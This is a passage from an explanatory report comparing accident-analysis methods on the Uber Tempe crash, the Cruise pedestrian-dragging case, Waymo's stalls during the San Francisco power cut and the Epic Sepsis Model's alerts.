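Stanton and colleagues drew a diagram of 13 functions for the Uber crash and judged that 7 had not worked as needed for safe operation. Those 7 concerned the pedestrian's choice of where and when to cross, the software's classification, warning and braking, and the driver's attention. The diagram does not include governments or regulators.

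This application makes little use of FRAM's central idea, that accidents can arise when ordinary variations coincide. A disabled braking system does not vary, and a list of functions that went wrong looks much like the lists of failures that other methods produce. The final NTSB data would support an analysis closer to that idea. In the three minutes before the crash, seven of the driver's downward glances lasted at least three seconds, and the longest lasted 6.9, so long glances were normal on that trip. Drivers also routinely met pedestrians away from crosswalks, and software still in development could be expected to produce unstable classifications. These things usually did not coincide, but this time the driver looked down for five seconds, covering all but the last second of the 5.6 in which the software was failing to predict Herzberg's path.

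### How the authors rated the methods

Stanton and colleagues judged all eight methods against several sets of criteria. One was how many of six system levels, from equipment up to government, each method covers. Another was seven tenets about accidents taken from Rasmussen. According to these tenets, accidents have many interacting contributing factors, which involve many people. The levels of the system are poorly connected, with poor feedback between them. Practice drifts from safe to unsafe under economic and other pressures. Several triggering events then coincide, each unlikely to do much harm alone.

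| Method | How it presents the Uber crash | Levels covered (of 6) | Tenets met (of 7) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AcciMap | 39 decisions, actions and events, linked across levels | 6 | 6 |
| CAST | Flaws in control and feedback at each level | 6 | 5 |
| EAST-BL (Event Analysis of Systemic Teamwork) | Networks of tasks, information and people, with 22 of 61 points performing poorly | 5 | 5 |
| Fault tree | Immediate causes that combined to produce the collision | 4 | 5 |
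| HFACS (Human Factors Analysis and Classification Scheme) | Failures in four categories, from unsafe acts to organisational influences | 4 | 5 |
| STEP (Sequential Timed Event Plotting) | A timeline for each actor | 4 | 5 |
| FRAM | 13 linked functions, 7 of them off normal | 4 | 3 |
| Bow-Tie | Threats, failed defences and consequences | 3 | 4 |

The researchers recommended AcciMap and rated it the most practical method. These are their own judgements, based on their expertise and their experience of carrying out the eight analyses. They do not seem to have favoured their own work, since they did not recommend EAST-BL, which Stanton helped to create. But they acknowledge that AcciMap was likely to do well against Rasmussen's tenets because Rasmussen devised it.

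Some of the paper's ratings are hard to reconcile with its descriptions. It describes FRAM as showing interactions adequately and taking a systems approach, and fault trees as doing neither. Yet it rates the fault tree as meeting five tenets and FRAM as meeting only three.

AcciMap fails only one tenet, drift towards danger, but that tenet matters in this case. An AcciMap can show the single driver and the disabled braking system side by side, but it cannot show protections disappearing over time. The paper suggests adding diagrams of feedback loops, which some CAST analysts already use for this purpose.

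### Whether the method or the evidence made the difference

The same team applied all eight methods to the same facts, so the differences between the results come mainly from the methods. Governments and standards bodies appear in the AcciMap and the CAST analysis, while the fault tree, the timeline and the FRAM model leave them out. The choice of method thus determined how far up the analysis went. But no method could correct the facts that went into it, and the NTSB's final report contradicts or corrects several of them:

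| Subject | Stanton and colleagues | Final NTSB report |
|---|---|---|
| Street lighting | None where Herzberg crossed | Streetlights lit her path well enough for a driver to see her |
| Classification | Software identified the pedestrian at the third attempt | Software never classified her as a pedestrian |
| Emergency braking | Software called for it, but engineers had disabled it | Uber's software suppressed braking for a second, then did not brake hard because it could no longer avoid a collision |
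| Guidance on road testing | None | SAE International, an engineering standards body, had issued guidelines in 2015 that covered driver training and oversight |
| Driver looks up | About 0.5 seconds before impact | About 1 second before impact |

These corrections change the explanation of the crash. Better street lighting is one of the 21 recommendations, and the AcciMap lists a lack of technical guidance as a cause of some of Uber's choices. An analyst who knew of the 2015 guidelines would ask what Uber had done with them. None of the eight descriptions mentions that the software discarded Herzberg's tracking history, which the NTSB explained only in its later reports.

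The CAST conclusion, that control failed more than feedback, also needs revision. Uber had many controls over its drivers, including three weeks of training, a ban on phones, posters next to the drivers' lounge and a disciplinary code that prescribed dismissal for using a phone at the wheel, according to the NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report*. Uber did not always apply the code, but the larger problem was the feedback it lost by seldom watching the camera recordings. Uber told the NTSB that managers checked some recordings at random, but it kept records only of the checks that uncovered an infraction, so nobody could tell from the 18 drivers it caught whether phone use was rare or common.

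Most camera checks followed a report about a driver. When Uber still put two people in each car, it encouraged them to report colleagues who broke the rules, according to IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude*. Uber therefore also weakened the camera checks when it removed the second person.

Uber had better feedback about the car. It regularly reviewed video from the car's outward-facing cameras because its engineers used the video to develop the software, and drivers were debriefed for 10 to 15 minutes after every shift. But the press reports that Macrae cites describe incidents that nobody reviewed for days. According to the NTSB, outside consultants recommended additional feedback mechanisms within the self-driving group after the crash, and Uber reorganised its teams partly to improve the link between development and testing.

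Based on the final evidence, missing feedback seems at least as important as missing control. Most of this evidence was not in the sources that Stanton and colleagues used, which probably explains much of the difference. But they did know that the car had not warned its driver, which is also missing feedback.

CAST's categories are also partly responsible, because the same omission can count as a failure of either control or feedback. If a supervisor does not watch the recordings, the supervisor lacks feedback about the driver, but the manager above, who never made the supervisor watch them, has failed to exercise control. The paper's list of flaws puts delays and communication failures under both the execution of control actions and feedback. Counts of control and feedback failures therefore depend on the level from which the analyst looks, so it is more useful to know where the loop broke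 than how the failure was labelled.

For *Accident Case Study Analysis of Developmental Automated Driving System Collison*, Appicharla (2024) had access to the final NTSB report but still reached a different kind of conclusion from earlier analyses. The paper combined the Swiss cheese model, in which accidents happen when holes in successive defences line up, with a method for finding management failures and psychological research on bias. The underlying causes it identified were largely biases, including "techno-solutionism", which means treating a problem as purely technical and ignoring its social setting. An analyst who builds a theory of bias into the method will almost inevitably find biases, so better evidence alone would not make different methods reach the same conclusions.

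### Whether analysts agree

A different team might not have found the same 39 contributions. In her thesis on AcciMap, Branford observed that people had assumed the method was valid and reliable without testing whether its results could be reproduced. Stanton and colleagues also conceded that there was little or no evidence on the validity or reliability of most of their eight methods.

In a later study, *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods*, Hulme and Stanton had thirty expert analysts apply AcciMap, CAST and a newer method called AcciNet. The analysts spent 180 hours on the work, and the researchers made 360 comparisons of the results. For all three methods the correlation was positive but only weak to moderate. Different analysts agreed significantly more when they used CAST than when they used either of the others. Individual analysts were about equally consistent with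 themselves whichever method they used. CAST's advantage may come from its ready-made categories of control flaws, since AcciMap analysts have to invent their own.

Because analysts can agree and still be wrong, Hulme, Stanton and colleagues, in *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?*, compared results from the same three methods with a reference analysis by experts. All three methods scored moderately, which Hulme and colleagues judged unsatisfactory. The reference was itself an expert opinion, so an analyst who departed from it was not necessarily mistaken. Still, Stanton, Salmon and Walker, who had recommended AcciMap in 2019, co-wrote this less favourable study. The 39 contributions are best read as one team's account of the crash, and their number should not be compared with another team's count for a different accident.

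A standard list of factors might bring analysts closer together. *Developing a contributing factor classification scheme for Rasmussen's AcciMap* (2017) presents one for organised outdoor activities, with 14 codes for parts of the system and 107 specific factors beneath them. Stanton and colleagues want something similar for cars. Such a list gives analysts a common vocabulary and lets them add up results from many accidents, but it can confine them to kinds of failure that somebody has already thought of, which is a serious drawback with new technology. A list drawn up before 2018 would probably have had no entry for software that discards an object's history when it reclassifies the object.

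### Hindsight

Everyone who analyses an accident knows how it ended, which can bias their analysis. Appicharla distinguishes hindsight bias, which makes people exaggerate what others could have foreseen, from outcome bias, which makes them judge a decision by its result.

According to the NTSB, Uber's test cars were involved in 37 crashes and other incidents while driving themselves between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting Herzberg's death. In 33 of them another vehicle hit the test car, 25 times from behind. The NTSB does not report whether needless braking led to any of those 25. But an engineer who read this record in early 2018 would have had more reason to worry about being hit from behind than about hitting a pedestrian. That makes the decision to suppress sudden braking easier to understand, though it is still open to criticism because it relied on the safety driver when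 Uber had just left that driver to work alone.

The wording of a diagram can also introduce hindsight bias. The FRAM analysis lists checking the road for traffic among the things Herzberg apparently did not do, but the collision alone does not establish that she never looked. The NTSB could not determine whether she failed to see the car, misjudged its speed or expected it to brake, and video shows her looking towards it about a second before impact.

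CAST gives some protection against this because the analyst has to reconstruct what each controller knew and believed. AcciMap gives less because, as Stanton and colleagues acknowledge, it highlights decisions more than the influences on them. Analysts using any method can also compare the accident with ordinary days. A condition present on thousands of uneventful trips along this route cannot explain the crash by itself, though it may have made a crash more likely.

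### Where an analyst should stop

An AcciMap traces causes only as high as the top level of its chart, and analysts choose which actors to include. The usual version has six levels, but researchers later added two more for national and international committees, so analysts now find causes at levels the older chart lacked. By contrast, the NTSB's probable cause stops at the driver, and Green objects to this. According to Appicharla, some safety researchers think analysts now pay too much attention to the higher levels and should balance them against mistakes on the front line.

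Stanton and Salmon (2020), in *Actor Map and AcciMap*, describe the broader influences on the Uber crash as "necessary for the collision to occur". This means that Herzberg would have lived if any one of them had been absent, which is a stronger claim than an arrow on a chart can establish.

A more modest rule would include a higher-level factor only if evidence connects it to the events below and a different decision there would probably have changed them. Uber's removal of the second person, which left nobody in the car to notice the driver's phone, meets both conditions. Arizona's light regulation is a weaker case because, although Uber tested under it, nobody has measured whether stricter rules prevent crashes. The lack of international standards is weaker still, because guidelines on driver oversight already existed and it is unclear whether an international standard would have changed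 what Uber did.

This rule would make most AcciMaps shorter. It would also exclude influences that may be real but are hard to prove, such as commercial pressure, so an analyst might prefer to keep them on the chart and mark them as conjecture.

### Other AI incidents and the choice of method

Analysts have begun to use these methods on other AI failures, especially those involving vehicles. Appicharla cites 2022 work in which Read and colleagues used AcciMap to study automated-vehicle accidents. *In use monitoring of AVs Road Incident Taxonomy*, from the British transport research organisation TRL, names AcciMap as one way to analyse the more serious incidents involving automated vehicles. TRL reasons that data from the driving system may not show why an incident happened, and that investigators might otherwise blame the system for something that other factors caused. Researchers have also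 applied CAST to a set of 100 AI incidents.

AcciMap is a good starting point when it is unclear which organisations played a part. Stanton and colleagues found it quick to learn and apply, and its chart prompts the analyst to look beyond the company that operated the AI. CAST takes more time and expertise, but its results seem to depend less on who carries out the analysis. It suits cases like Uber's driver cameras, where a protection existed but did not work. FRAM is the most promising of the three when everyone did roughly what they did every day and harm still followed. However, it requires detailed knowledge of ordinary work, and investigators may find few records of that after an accident.

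None of the three methods can estimate how much difference a change would have made. For the Uber crash, the best evidence on that came from braking calculations, computer simulations and track tests.

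## Driverless taxis and their remote staff

The safety driver in Tempe could have stopped the car by touching the brake. A driverless taxi has nobody in that seat. The company employs remote staff who watch through the car's cameras and advise its software, but usually can't steer or brake. The software therefore has to detect that it needs help, ask for it, and keep the car safe until someone answers. This handoff failed in opposite ways in two San Francisco cases. In October 2023, a Cruise car moved before remote staff could react, and in December 2025, Waymo cars stood in traffic waiting for remote staff to respond.

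### The Cruise crash

At 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, a woman crossing a street against the signal paused in front of an oncoming Nissan. Its driver hit her at about 22 mph and fled. The impact threw her into the next lane, in front of an empty taxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph, ran over her and stopped. A twentieth of a second later, it started moving again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

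Cruise hired Exponent, an engineering consultancy, to find the technical cause of the crash, and the law firm Quinn Emanuel to examine its dealings with regulators. Cruise (2024) released both reports together, with parts of Exponent's blacked out. Both firms relied mainly on Cruise's records and staff, and neither assessed Cruise's safety processes. In *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, the engineer Philip Koopman (2024) combined the two reports' timelines and drew the safety lessons they had left out. His paper is a system analysis, though it doesn't use a formal method such as CAST.

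The dragging began when Cruise's software misjudged where the car had hit the woman. The software chose its response to a collision partly by the point of impact. In this case, a frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but a side impact made the car look for a place to stop in the outermost lane. The software located the impact from tracking data recorded just before it. The woman was so close to the car that its laser sensors detected only her raised leg, and the software placed her at the car's side. The car was already in the outermost lane, but the edge of that lane was wrong on its map, so the software did not accept the position as a stopping place. The car stopped after 20 feet because her body resisted its motion, causing a mismatch in wheel speeds that the software registered as a fault. Otherwise, it might have continued for up to 100 feet.

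Exponent found no hardware failures or software faults that could have contributed. Koopman replies that a design can be inadequate for a situation even if nothing malfunctions. Cruise's software had also stopped consistently classifying the woman as a pedestrian, a problem Uber's software also had in Tempe. This did not affect the pull-over because, after a collision, Cruise's software treated anything that was not a vehicle as a possible person. The designers had allowed for uncertainty about what the car had hit, but not for a mistake about where the impact occurred.

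Exponent and Koopman differ over the first impact. Exponent calculated that the taxi would have avoided it by braking 0.78 seconds beforehand, just as the woman landed in the lane. The software first commanded braking 0.25 seconds before impact. Yet Exponent wrote in its summary that the collision may have been unavoidable even if the software had reacted to the Nissan hitting her, 2.9 seconds before the taxi did. That is hard to reconcile with its calculation, which leaves about two seconds to spare. Koopman also points out that the taxi sped up from about 5.5 to 13.5 mph while she was crossing its lane, because the software predicted she would be gone when it arrived. Exponent thinks a human driver would probably have hit her too, but that an attentive one would have noticed the impact and not driven on.

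It is unclear whether anyone at Cruise had analysed the hazard of pulling over with a person under the car. Koopman quotes staff who dismissed tracking a pedestrian through such a collision as an "insane hypothetical", but they said this after the crash, so it is better evidence of their attitude than of what they had analysed beforehand. An STPA of the pull-over could have identified a person under the car as a danger without an engineer having to foresee the Nissan's role in the crash. Cruise's later recall notice, filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), describes the danger in similarly general terms, as a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

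### Who knew that the car had moved

Cruise's remote staff, who were contractors in Arizona, connected to the car within five seconds, when it was already pulling over. According to notes from a later internal interview, one of them saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and heard bumps, and another saw the car moving to the side. Koopman infers that they seemed to know about the dragging almost immediately, but the notes support a weaker conclusion, that they saw the car move. Quinn Emanuel could not interview either person, and Fortune (2024) reported that the investigation never established exactly what the remote team saw.

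The information spread slowly through the company:

| Time | Who | What they had |
|---|---|---|
| Within 5 seconds | Remote contractors | Video and sound from the moving car |
| That night | A contractor at the scene | Photographs of a trail of blood behind the car |
| 2:14 a.m. | Cruise staff | Access to the full video, but no alert that it was ready |
| 3:45 a.m. | A director, then a chat channel of 77 employees | His deduction, from remote-assistance data, that the car had moved with her underneath |
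| 6:00 a.m. | More than 100 employees | Discussion of the dragging at a crisis meeting |
| 10:30 a.m. | NHTSA officials | Video over a faulty connection, with no mention of the dragging |

Cruise's incident team first classified the crash as minor, based on what remote assistance had reported. There is no sign that anyone at Cruise spoke to the remote contractors about the crash until more than a week later. One employee told Quinn Emanuel that the team had abandoned its response plan because it took too much manual work. A bystander called the emergency services, and there is no sign that Cruise did.

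Before the first briefings on 3 October, Cruise's staff decided to play the full video and wait for questions. Connection problems probably kept officials in three meetings from seeing it properly, and Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging. According to notes from their preparation for the NHTSA meeting, a company lawyer had called the dragging the "biggest issue". Cruise sent NHTSA the full video within hours and discussed the dragging with the city's police, fire and transport officials. But it left the dragging out of its one-day and ten-day written reports to NHTSA, and even after its leaders knew otherwise, it kept telling journalists that the car had stopped immediately.

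Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an "us versus them" attitude to regulators, but did not find that the evidence showed Cruise meant to mislead them. The firm interviewed no regulators and could not tell which video Cruise had shown to California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith (2024) notes that GM was also the firm's client and that the report does not cover GM's internal discussions. The DMV, which maintained that it had learned of the dragging from another agency, suspended Cruise's driverless permit on 24 October.

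In November Cruise recalled 950 cars because of how they responded to collisions. A software change could address how the car pulled over, but not the failure to pass information from Arizona to the people briefing regulators. Eleven employees involved in the briefings left, including the chief executive, and the company cut its workforce by 24 percent.

Cruise's cars had driven more than five million miles before one injured a pedestrian. When engineers asked on 3 October whether to ground the fleet until they had a fix, the chief executive and the chief operating officer decided against it. They cited the cars' overall record, which provided little evidence of how a car would behave after running someone over.

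Koopman suggests, without direct evidence, that Cruise may have designed its cars to move off quickly because people had criticised them for blocking streets. He recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. That would have helped here, since staff connected within seconds, but waiting is less safe when nobody answers.

### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco, and many traffic lights went dark. Waymo's cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but the software sometimes sends a remote agent a request to confirm that it is safe to proceed, and the car waits for the answer. Three days later, Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reported that the cars had crossed more than 7,000 dark signals on the day of the outage, but that a spike in requests had created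 a backlog and some cars had waited long enough to add to the congestion.

Waymo (2026) gave figures in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which licenses paid rides. Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 of its cars spent some time in the affected area. Requests rose well above normal at about 5 p.m., and Waymo suspended the service at about 5:55. The CPUC defines a stoppage as two minutes or more in which a car cannot proceed without outside help, and the cars logged 1,593 of these. Over 96 percent ended with the car driving on by itself, and people had to retrieve the rest. Waymo adds that some stops had other causes, such as ordinary congestion. The county transport authority, SFCTA, wrote that over 1,500 robotaxis had stalled, apparently confusing stops with cars.

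The city's evidence comes from emergency calls and staff reports. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) reports 42 incidents involving driverless cars that afternoon and evening, compared with six on the previous Saturday. A stopped Waymo delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes. The city admits that its records are incomplete and that the effects of the cars can be hard to separate from those of the power cut.

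These records support much of Waymo's account, since reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after the surge in requests began. But firefighters answering the call to the substation at about 2:20 p.m. found a Waymo blocking traffic and had to move it to let other crews through. The backlog formed at 5 p.m., too late to explain that stop. The timing also shows that suspending the service did not quickly clear the cars already on the road.

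During the December disruption, emergency dispatchers also had to wait on the telephone. They called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent 2 hours and 36 minutes on the line, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Dispatchers had already had trouble with the hotline during an emergency in June 2025, when they made five calls totalling 38 minutes without getting an effective response. At a city hearing in March 2026, Waymo apologised for the December disruption and acknowledged that the surge had also slowed its answers to the hotline.

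A backlog is a convincing explanation for many of the stops, but outsiders cannot tell how many it caused. According to SFCTA, Waymo declined to tell the hearing how long its cars had obstructed traffic or how many remote staff it had per car. Waymo also keeps its detailed stoppage reports confidential.

### Why reasonable requests overwhelmed the staff

In February 2026, Waymo reported having about 70 remote staff on duty worldwide for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43 cars (Waymo, 2026). That can be enough when cars need help at different times, but a power cut causes the same problem for many cars at once.

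Waits can grow quickly once requests exceed what the agents can answer, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose 20 agents serve San Francisco, each request takes one minute, and the cars normally average 8 requests a minute, independently of one another. Under the Poisson distribution, which describes counts of independent events, the chance of more than 20 requests in a given minute is about 1 in 10,000. If a power cut raises the average to 22, which is 10 percent more than the agents can answer, the queue grows by 2 cars a minute on average. After 55 minutes, 110 cars are waiting, and a new request takes 110 ÷ 20 = 5.5 minutes to reach an agent.

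The real queue may behave worse, because a waiting car can block others. In a post for Stanford CIS, Smith noted that some robotaxis were blocking others, so staff might have to free particular cars first. That is difficult if the system treats each car separately. Most agents also cannot move a stopped car themselves; only a US-based team that responds to crashes and safety incidents can, according to The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026).

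Mexico Business News' *California Probes Waymo Robotaxi Stalls After SF Power Outage* reported that Koopman called the outage an "operational management failure". Waymo's account partly supports him, since the company had introduced the confirmation requests during its early deployment and was now adapting them to a larger fleet. Requesting help at a dark junction was cautious for any one car, but testing the driving software in a single car would not have revealed the shortage of agents.

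Waymo has since added an alert for sudden rises in these requests. In STAMP's terms, the alert gives the people controlling the fleet feedback that they lacked or received too late. Waymo can also mark an area as blacked out so that cars there send fewer requests, which means that more cars will cross dark junctions without a human check. The 7,000 crossings are only limited evidence that this is safe, because Waymo has not said how many of them an agent confirmed.

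### Recalls and orders in 2026

Senator Markey's office asked seven companies about their remote operations in February 2026. Markey (2026) told NHTSA in a letter calling for federal oversight that the companies had refused to disclose how often remote staff intervene. Without that figure, regulators cannot judge whether a company has enough staff for an emergency. San Francisco asked the state to require emergency plans that scale with fleet size and to have companies test them with local agencies. While reviewing a request from Waymo, CPUC (2026) staff asked the company for its procedures to keep riders safe during disruptions.

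Other problems had less to do with remote staff. In June Waymo recalled nearly 4,000 robotaxis after several drove past closed ramps into construction sites (Miller, 2026, *Nearly 4,000 robotaxis recalled over risk of driving in construction zones*). In November the DMV ordered the company off California's freeways, calling its cars an imminent hazard. Waymo linked the stoppage to encounters with construction zones on Highway 101 (KTVU, 2026, *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'*). The cars evidently still had trouble with construction zones after the recall, though the two cases may involve different faults.

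Waymo's main defence is data showing that its cars are significantly less likely than human drivers to cause crashes with serious injuries. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) reports this alongside a CNN investigation that found disruption to emergency services and close calls with pedestrians and cyclists. Both findings can be true, because crash rates do not include the harm to a patient whose ambulance is stuck behind a robotaxi, and an average over millions of ordinary miles reveals little about a day when hundreds of cars need help at once.

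Similar disruptions continued in 2026. Trock's *Dead Waymo Robotaxi Batteries Left Cars Stranded In San Francisco Traffic Jam* (2026) reports that Waymo cars ran out of battery power in San Francisco during the holiday gridlock of 4 July and blocked traffic for hours. When heavy rain flooded Bay Area streets on 18 November, Waymo had already tracked the storm and reduced its fleet, and it paused the service at about 11 a.m. But one car still blocked a flooded junction and flooding disabled another, according to The Machine Record's *Waymo suspended its Bay Area robotaxi service on Nov. 18, 2026* (2026).

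## The Epic Sepsis Model and the number of its alerts

Waymo's remote staff fell behind when requests from many cars arrived at once. Hospital warning software can also overload nurses and doctors, because somebody has to check each alert whether or not the patient is in danger. One well-studied example is the Epic Sepsis Model, which scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis. Epic Systems, a leading American supplier of electronic health records, released it in 2018. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it by 2021, when outside researchers reported that it performed poorly.

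Sepsis is a life-threatening response to infection that damages the body's own organs. About one in three patients who die in American hospitals has it. Each hour's delay in treatment is associated with a 4 percent rise in mortality, according to evidence cited in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026). But the early signs are ambiguous, and doctors can often be certain that a patient had sepsis only in retrospect.

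### From a score to an alert

Version 1 of the model is a logistic regression, a formula that gives each input a fixed weight and combines the inputs into a risk score from 0 to 100. The inputs come from the patient's record and include age, laboratory results and medication. The software recalculates the score every 15 to 20 minutes. Each hospital chooses a threshold, and staff get an alert when a patient's score reaches it. Epic recommended a threshold between 5 and 8. A lower threshold catches more sepsis but causes more false alarms.

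To train such a model, a developer has to label which past patients had sepsis and decide when it began. Epic took the labels from billing codes and set the onset at the time a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics or laboratory tests. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers who later tested the model, objected that clinicians sometimes miss sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he describes the model's target as "sepsis that was recognized by clinicians at the time it was recognized by clinicians".

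Antibiotic orders were also among the inputs. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so the order can raise the score when a warning is no longer useful. Researchers call this label leakage, because information about the answer leaks into the inputs. It can make a model look accurate in a test on old records without helping doctors or patients in practice.

### The 2021 test at Michigan

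Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested version 1 of the Epic Sepsis Model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan's hospital. They found an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) of 0.63, which is the probability that the model gives a randomly chosen patient who develops sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient who does not. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. AUROC does not measure how often an alert is right, although Tech Brew's *Disease-flagging medical algorithm performs substantially worse than reported* (2021) described the model as correct 63 percent of the time.

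The counts of alerts do reveal that. At a threshold of 6, the model flagged 6,971 hospitalisations, or 18 percent. Sepsis occurred in 2,552, of which the model missed 1,709 and caught the other 843. The positive predictive value, the share of alerts that turn out to be correct, was therefore

843 ÷ 6,971 ≈ 12%.

Staff would have had to check about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. And clinicians had already given most of the 843 antibiotics in time, meaning before the onset of sepsis or within three hours after it. Only 183 had not received them. For each of those 183, the model flagged

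6,971 ÷ 183 ≈ 38 patients.

The study gives the 183 patients as 7 percent of all sepsis cases. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* instead reported them as 7 percent of the cases that clinicians missed, but that share can be estimated and is higher. Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model* reports that 60 percent of the 1,709 patients the model missed got timely antibiotics anyway, which leaves about 680 who got neither an alert nor timely treatment. Adding the 183 gives about 870 patients who were treated late or not at all, and the model flagged 21 percent of them. Flagging 18 percent of all patients at random would have caught about 18 percent of this group, so the model did little better than chance for the patients who most needed a warning.

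Wong, Otles and colleagues wrote that so many alerts created "a large burden of alert fatigue", but they measured alert burden, the number of alerts that staff would have to handle. A validation study cannot measure alert fatigue, which is the decline in people's response when there are too many alerts.

Epic replied that the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that a hospital does before using the model. It also pointed out that the model would probably have identified 183 patients who might otherwise have been missed. But the threshold of 6 was within Epic's recommended range, and Michigan's operations committee had chosen it for the hospital's alerts. The AUROC also doesn't depend on the threshold. A higher threshold would have produced fewer false alarms, but it could not have reduced the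 1,709 missed cases and would probably have added to them.

Two years later Epic made the opposite complaint about another study. EHRIntelligence reported that, at thresholds of 8 to 10, the study found clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached the threshold. Epic told Becker's Hospital Review, for *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds*, that most of its customers used a threshold several points lower, which would give earlier alerts. Epic was right both times about how the threshold affects alerts, but changing it only reduces late or missed warnings by adding false ones, or the reverse. A hospital that wants fewer of both needs a model that ranks patients better.

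Michigan was not an unusually bad site. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) reports a pooled AUROC of 0.65 from three studies of version 1 of the model. In one of those studies, the AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 across nine hospitals and was lowest at the two where sepsis was most common.

### Alerts that arrive after the doctor's suspicion

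In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024) tested how much the model depended on what clinicians already suspected. They calculated its accuracy three times on 77,582 hospitalisations at Michigan, each time discarding more of the later scores. The strictest test counted only scores from before a clinician ordered antibiotics, intravenous fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, any of which may indicate that someone suspects sepsis.

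| Scores counted | AUROC | Positive predictive value | Sepsis cases flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| All, until discharge | 0.87 | 16% | 79% |
| Before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 8% | 38% |
| Also before the first such order | 0.47 | 5% | 20% |

In 85 percent of sepsis cases, one of these orders came before the patient met the criteria. Before the orders, the model was no better than guessing.

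Leakage explains only part of the drop, since any model has less data early in a hospital stay. Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing assessments, demographics and past visits, with no information about orders. Under the same restriction, its AUROC fell by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51, while that of Epic's model fell by 0.15. On this rough comparison, more than half of the drop in Epic's model might have happened without leakage. The researchers suspect the antibiotic input but did not test Epic's model without it.

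The same timing problem appeared at two county hospitals in Houston, which began using version 1 in December 2022, shortly after Epic had released its successor. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues (2024), in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model in 2 county emergency departments*, examined 145,885 emergency department visits from the following year. The model produced alerts in 7,183 visits, and in 2,253 of those the patient had sepsis at some point during the stay. In half of these sepsis cases the alert came after sepsis had begun, so the median warning time was zero minutes.

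The study reports a positive predictive value of 7.6 percent, based on 550 patients who developed sepsis within six hours after an alert. It also reports that 1,126 patients had an alert in the six hours before sepsis, which would raise the value to about 16 percent. The paper does not reconcile the two counts. The model's slowness may also not be the only reason for the median of zero. In Houston the alert was a pop-up that appeared only when a doctor or nurse opened the patient's chart. If the researchers timed alerts from when they appeared on the screen, some of the delay was the time before anyone opened the chart.

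### More alerts for fewer patients

A hospital's alert burden can also rise suddenly without any change to the software. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) followed version 1 in four health systems in early 2020, counting at most one alert per patient per day. It compared the third week before each system's first COVID-19 case with the third week after it. The number of patients fell by 35 percent, from 10,159 to 6,634, as hospitals cancelled planned operations. Daily alerts rose by 43 percent, from 953 to 1,363.

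The share of patients with an alert thus rose from 9 to 21 percent. Some of that increase would have occurred because healthier people stayed away. If none of the missing patients would have set off an alert, the same 953 alerts among 6,634 patients would have made the share 14 percent. The most likely explanation for the rest of the rise is that the patients who did come in were sicker.

Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020, three to four weeks after admitting its first COVID-19 patient, because nurses reported that there were too many. In STAMP's terms, the nurses' reports were the feedback, and the hospital had the means and the authority to act on it.

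The study did not check how many of the additional alerts were correct, but even correct alerts can overload staff because they can take as long to check as false ones, or longer. The average hospital in the study went from about 40 alerts a day to 57. If each alert took ten minutes to check (an invented figure), the daily work would have risen from nearly 7 hours to 9.5, at a time when staff had little to spare. More than a quarter of patients in hospital during the first wave died or needed intensive care, so many correct alerts may have concerned people nurses were already watching closely. Hospitals had also designed their response to sepsis alerts for bacterial infections, so it did not necessarily suit patients with a virus.

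Kamran and colleagues cite earlier work which found that version 1 ranked patients about equally well whether or not they had COVID-19, despite the large difference in alerts. Someone looking only at the AUROC would have seen little reason to pause the model.

### Version 2 and the rarity of sepsis

Epic released a second version in 2022 that changed several things critics had objected to. STAT's *Epic overhauls popular sepsis algorithm criticized for faulty alarms* reported, based on company documents, that Epic had adopted a more widely accepted definition of sepsis onset, made the model rely less on antibiotic orders, and recommended training it on each hospital's own data. The new model combines many small decision trees instead of using a single weighted sum.

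*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested the updated Epic model on 227,091 hospital encounters at four health systems, each of which had tuned it to its own patients. To make the sites comparable, the researchers set each site's threshold so that the model caught 60 percent of sepsis cases.

| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | AUROC | Patients without sepsis correctly left unflagged | Positive predictive value |
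|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 0.82 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 0.85 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare, Atlanta | 3.5% | 0.90 | 94% | 25% |
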